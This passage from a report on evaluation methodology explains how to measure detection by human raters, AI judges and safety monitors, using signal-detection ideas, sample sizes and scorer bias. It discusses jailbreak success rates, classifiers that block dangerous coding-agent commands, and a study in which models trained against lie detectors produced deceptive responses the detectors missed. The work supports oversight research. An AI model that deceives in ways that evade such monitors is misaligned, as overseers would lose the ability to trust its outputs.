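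The choice of requests matters as much as the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying with only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Raters who are asked "did the model comply?" instead of "did the model break this policy?" will count helpful answers to harmless requests as successful attempts, and the most helpful model will look the least safe.

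Side-by-side comparison only ranks models, so it cannot give a success rate. For example, a safe model can lose half its comparisons with another safe model.

### Doubtful cases and the judges trained on them

Yes/no labels don't show a rater's doubt when a response is ambiguous. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects AI judges, language models that rate other models' outputs in place of people. It compares two instructions, one to select a single answer and one to select every answer that seems reasonable. The paper calls the single-answer version "forced choice". When the options are "yes" and "no", this report calls it a yes/no judgment.

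Suppose that 30 of 100 responses are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly harmless, and 20 could reasonably be called either. Human raters and an AI judge may agree completely on which responses belong in each group. But if they have to choose "toxic" or "harmless", the human raters might call 16 of the ambiguous responses toxic and the AI judge only four. The measured attack success rate would then be 46% with human raters and 34% with the AI judge. The difference comes entirely from how they classify the ambiguous responses. Letting raters answer "maybe", or select both answers, would reveal this.

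Developers usually choose an AI judge by checking how often it agrees with human labels. In an experiment on toxicity with five commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge selected this way performed 34% worse than one selected using their own method. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports performance losses of up to 31%.

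An AI judge trained on human labels learns the raters' criterion as well as their knowledge. If the developers counted only ratings of 4 and 5 as successful attacks, the judge learns that cutoff. If half the training responses were harmful, it may learn to flag as readily as people do when harm is common, and most of its flags on ordinary traffic, where harm is rare, would then be false alarms. Measuring the judge's agreement with human labels would not reveal either problem, because the labels used for checking reflect the same cutoff and the same share of harmful responses.

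Rating scales add another difficulty with AI judges. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had AI judges rate each response ten times. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response, and ties between responses were common. A developer who collects only one rating per response cannot see this variation. Averaging several ratings per response would reduce the noise and break some ties, but it would not correct a bias that every rating shares.

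### One study from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to know how well its nurses check AI-written patient leaflets. It should first define the target error, such as a false or missing statement that could lead a patient to take a drug incorrectly. Two pharmacists then independently check a pool of leaflets and correct every mistake they find, to produce a set of clean leaflets.

A computer program plants the errors, which are either false statements or missing warnings. Asking the AI to write them may not work. When Peh and colleagues told a model to state a falsehood about their test materials, it refused every time and sometimes explained why, which gave the planted error away. To avoid giveaways, the program also makes a harmless edit of similar size to each clean leaflet, and people without medical training try to find the errors. The pharmacists rate how serious each error is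 before any nurse sees it.

If the nurses may use an AI assistant, the hospital also has to test what the assistant catches alone. When given the source document along with a draft, the model that Peh and colleagues tested corrected every error in all 15 runs. A nurse who only passed on such corrections would get a perfect score. This testing takes many runs. If the assistant misses an error in five runs out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10% takes 29 misses in a row.

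The nurses then work through four stages.

| Stage | Material for each nurse | What the nurse knows |
|---|---|---|
| Free report | Eight leaflets, four with one planted error each | That the task is to check the leaflets as at work |
| Cued yes/no with confidence | 40 single statements, 20 of them false | What kind of error to look for |
| Sets of four statements | 12 sets, six with one false statement and six with none | That each set contains at most one error |
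| Forced choice | 20 pairs of statements | That exactly one statement in each pair is false |

Free report has to come first because each later stage reveals more about what to look for. A nurse who has answered 40 questions about drug errors will expect drug errors when she goes back to checking a leaflet. The sets without a target show how often nurses flag a correct statement when they can answer "none".

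Because the order is fixed, nurses are more practiced and more tired by the last stage. To measure this effect, a second group can start with the pairs. The hospital should also use a different error each time a nurse is tested, and rotate the errors so that each one appears in every stage for some nurses. Since a leaflet can omit a warning but a single statement cannot, the comparison between stages should use only the false statements.

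The pattern of results suggests what to fix. If nurses are near chance even on pairs, they probably lack the necessary knowledge, and a drug database would help more than a reminder to be careful. If they do well on pairs but flag few statements, correct or incorrect, in the yes/no stage, they are too reluctant to flag, and the hospital can change its instructions. If they do well on single statements but miss the same errors in leaflets, highlighting every dose and drug name might help them find the right sentence.

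None of these stages predicts how many errors will reach patients, because half the statements in the yes/no stage are false and the nurses know it. For that prediction, another group could check leaflets during ordinary work for several weeks, with an error planted in about one statement in 100. A pharmacist would have to remove every planted error before a leaflet reached a patient.

Scorers must then decide which free reports identify an error. They should receive the comments in random order, without the nurse's name or group. One pair of scorers matches comments to the list of planted errors. Pharmacists without the list judge whether the remaining comments point to real problems. Peh and colleagues note that language models tend to favor their own text, so if an AI does the scoring, it should come from a different model family than the AI that wrote the leaflets.

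### How many people and how many faults

A surprise test works only once per person, so the approval-prompt study needed a new person for every observation. For a hit rate *p* measured on *n* people, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

In the study, 143 of 1,053 testers blocked the command, so *p* is 0.136 and the margin is 2.1 percentage points. With only 100 testers, the margin would be 6.7 points. A two-point margin would take about 1,130 testers, or about 2,400 if the hit rate were near 50%, where the margin is widest. For two groups of 1,053, the margin for the difference between them would be about three points.

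Clean items are much easier to collect, because each tester reviews dozens of harmless commands in a session. Recording how many of those the testers blocked would have given the missing false-alarm rate without recruiting anyone else.

Announced tests need fewer people because each person can judge many targets. But judgments by the same person tend to be alike, so ten judgments from one person provide less information than one each from ten people. If ρ is the correlation between two judgments by one person, *m* judgments provide as much information as *m*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ten targets each and a ρ of 0.1, about 215 people give the same two-point margin as 1,130 people with one target each. However, announced tests measure vigilance in people who know that a target is coming, so they are no use for estimating the unannounced rate.

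With 60 nurses and the same correlation, the hospital's yes/no stage would measure a hit rate near 69% to within about 4.5 points. The free-report stage, with four errors per nurse, would measure a hit rate near 22% to within about six points. These margins also assume that the hospital uses many different errors. If all 60 nurses looked for the same four, the study would measure the hit rate for those four precisely but provide little evidence about how often nurses catch other errors.

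The test by Trajectory Labs shows how large this difference can be. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. If all the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the test repeated each of its 72 scenarios ten times, and counting each scenario once raises the upper limit to about 4% of scenarios of that kind.

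### People and AI monitors on the same test

The approval-prompt study compared people who did not know what to look for with a classifier built to look for dangerous commands. This is a fair comparison of two ways to run a coding agent, since that is how each works in practice. A fair comparison of how well each can recognize danger would require giving people and the classifier the same commands, background information and description of what is dangerous. Anthropic improved the classifier by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and people would need that context too.

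Both also have to report false alarms on the same safe commands, or a monitor that blocks everything will score best. The classifier's 89% hit rate would mean a d′ of 3.9 if it blocked 0.4% of safe commands and 2.5 if it blocked 10%.

Monitors usually produce a score, so a tester can compare them with people directly by matching false-alarm rates. If people block 3% of safe commands, the tester sets the monitor's threshold so that it also blocks 3%, then compares how many dangerous commands each stops. This method doesn't assume anything about bell curves.

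Fixing the hit rate and comparing false alarms works equally well. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues did this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), using lie detectors that read a language model's internal activity and send suspicious responses to a more expensive reviewer. They set the detectors to catch between 60% and 99% of deceptive responses and reported how many truthful ones each setting flagged. When they trained a detector on one kind of data and used it on another, the false-positive rate could rise to impractical levels. A reader who saw only a 99% hit rate would not know that many truthful responses were also being sent to the reviewer.

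The 99% figure applies only to the responses used to set the threshold. After the researchers trained models using a detector at this threshold, 34% of the smallest model's responses and 14% of the largest model's were deceptive and undetected. A monitor's hit rate on old examples may therefore overstate how much it catches after a model has changed.

### Scoring errors that differ between conditions

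A comparison can go wrong even when its scorer is accurate overall. If a share α of attacks really succeeds, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

hit rate × α + false-alarm rate × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems for which half of all attacks really succeed. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but its labels give success rates of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply a hit rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 16% for the first, and 90% and 30% for the second. The judge's d′ is nearly the same for both, at 1.7 and 1.8, but its criterion *c* is 0.14 for the first and −0.38 for the second. The second system appears less safe because the judge flags its responses more readily.

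*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) measured this problem in a test of whether language models make unsupported claims about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. An automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.916 overall, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt's wording. With only 48 responses per wording, chance could explain that spread. A paired comparison gave clearer evidence. By the scorer's labels, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral prompt. When another language model rated the same 300 pairs of responses, the increase was 2.3 points and could have been zero. The scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8).

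No people rated the responses in that study, so it shows that AI raters disagreed, and the scorer may not have been the one that was wrong. In any case, if *p* is the true rate in one condition, false positives raise the measured rate by (false-positive rate) × (1 − *p*), and misses lower it by (miss rate) × *p*. The comparison is unbiased only if the net error is the same in both conditions.

A scorer can distort the measured difference between two conditions even if its error rates are the same in both. For example, if it has a false-positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20%, and the true rates of misbehavior are 50% and 10%, the measured rates are 45% and 17%. The true difference of 40 points shrinks to 28.

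In the hospital study, the danger of false credit is greatest if only one group of nurses uses an AI assistant, because the assistant may phrase vague suspicions so fluently that scorers count them as catches. If both groups actually find 20% of the errors, but scorers wrongly credit 10% of the misses in the assisted group and 2% in the other, the measured detection rates will be 28% and about 22%. Blind scoring only partly prevents this, because scorers may still react to the style of the comments.

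Researchers sometimes correct the measured rates using a small sample in which the scorer's errors are known. When Crayton tried this on a different pair of prompts, the correction reduced the measured difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval, −14.6 to 19.7, was too wide to be useful. Crayton instead recommends that raters who know neither the hypothesis nor the automatic scores rate matched cases from both conditions. Distinguishing false-positive rates ten points apart would take roughly 290 clean responses per condition.

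The way sessions are selected can distort a comparison before scoring begins. Anthropic took real coding sessions that a safety system had already flagged and graded them for how much harm they contained and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the safety system flags milder incidents more readily in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode will be lower even if the two modes are equally safe.

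### What a report should disclose

- The exact question, the answer options, and what the judges knew about the kind, number and location of faults.
- The definition of a target, who confirmed the targets and clean items, and how the testers made or chose the clean items.
- The base rate in the test and the base rates expected in use, with the predictive value at each.
- The number of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes for each condition, with "not sure" answers counted separately.
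- For ratings, the full table of ratings for targets and clean items, so that readers can draw the ROC curve themselves.
- For free reports, the rule for matching comments to faults, the scorers' agreement, and the number of confirmed findings that nobody had planted.
- For attacks, the number of attempts per request and whether one success was enough.
- The number of people, of different faults and of judgments per person, with margins of error that allow for repeated judgments.
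- The scorer's error rates in each condition, and whether people and AI monitors saw the same items with the same information.
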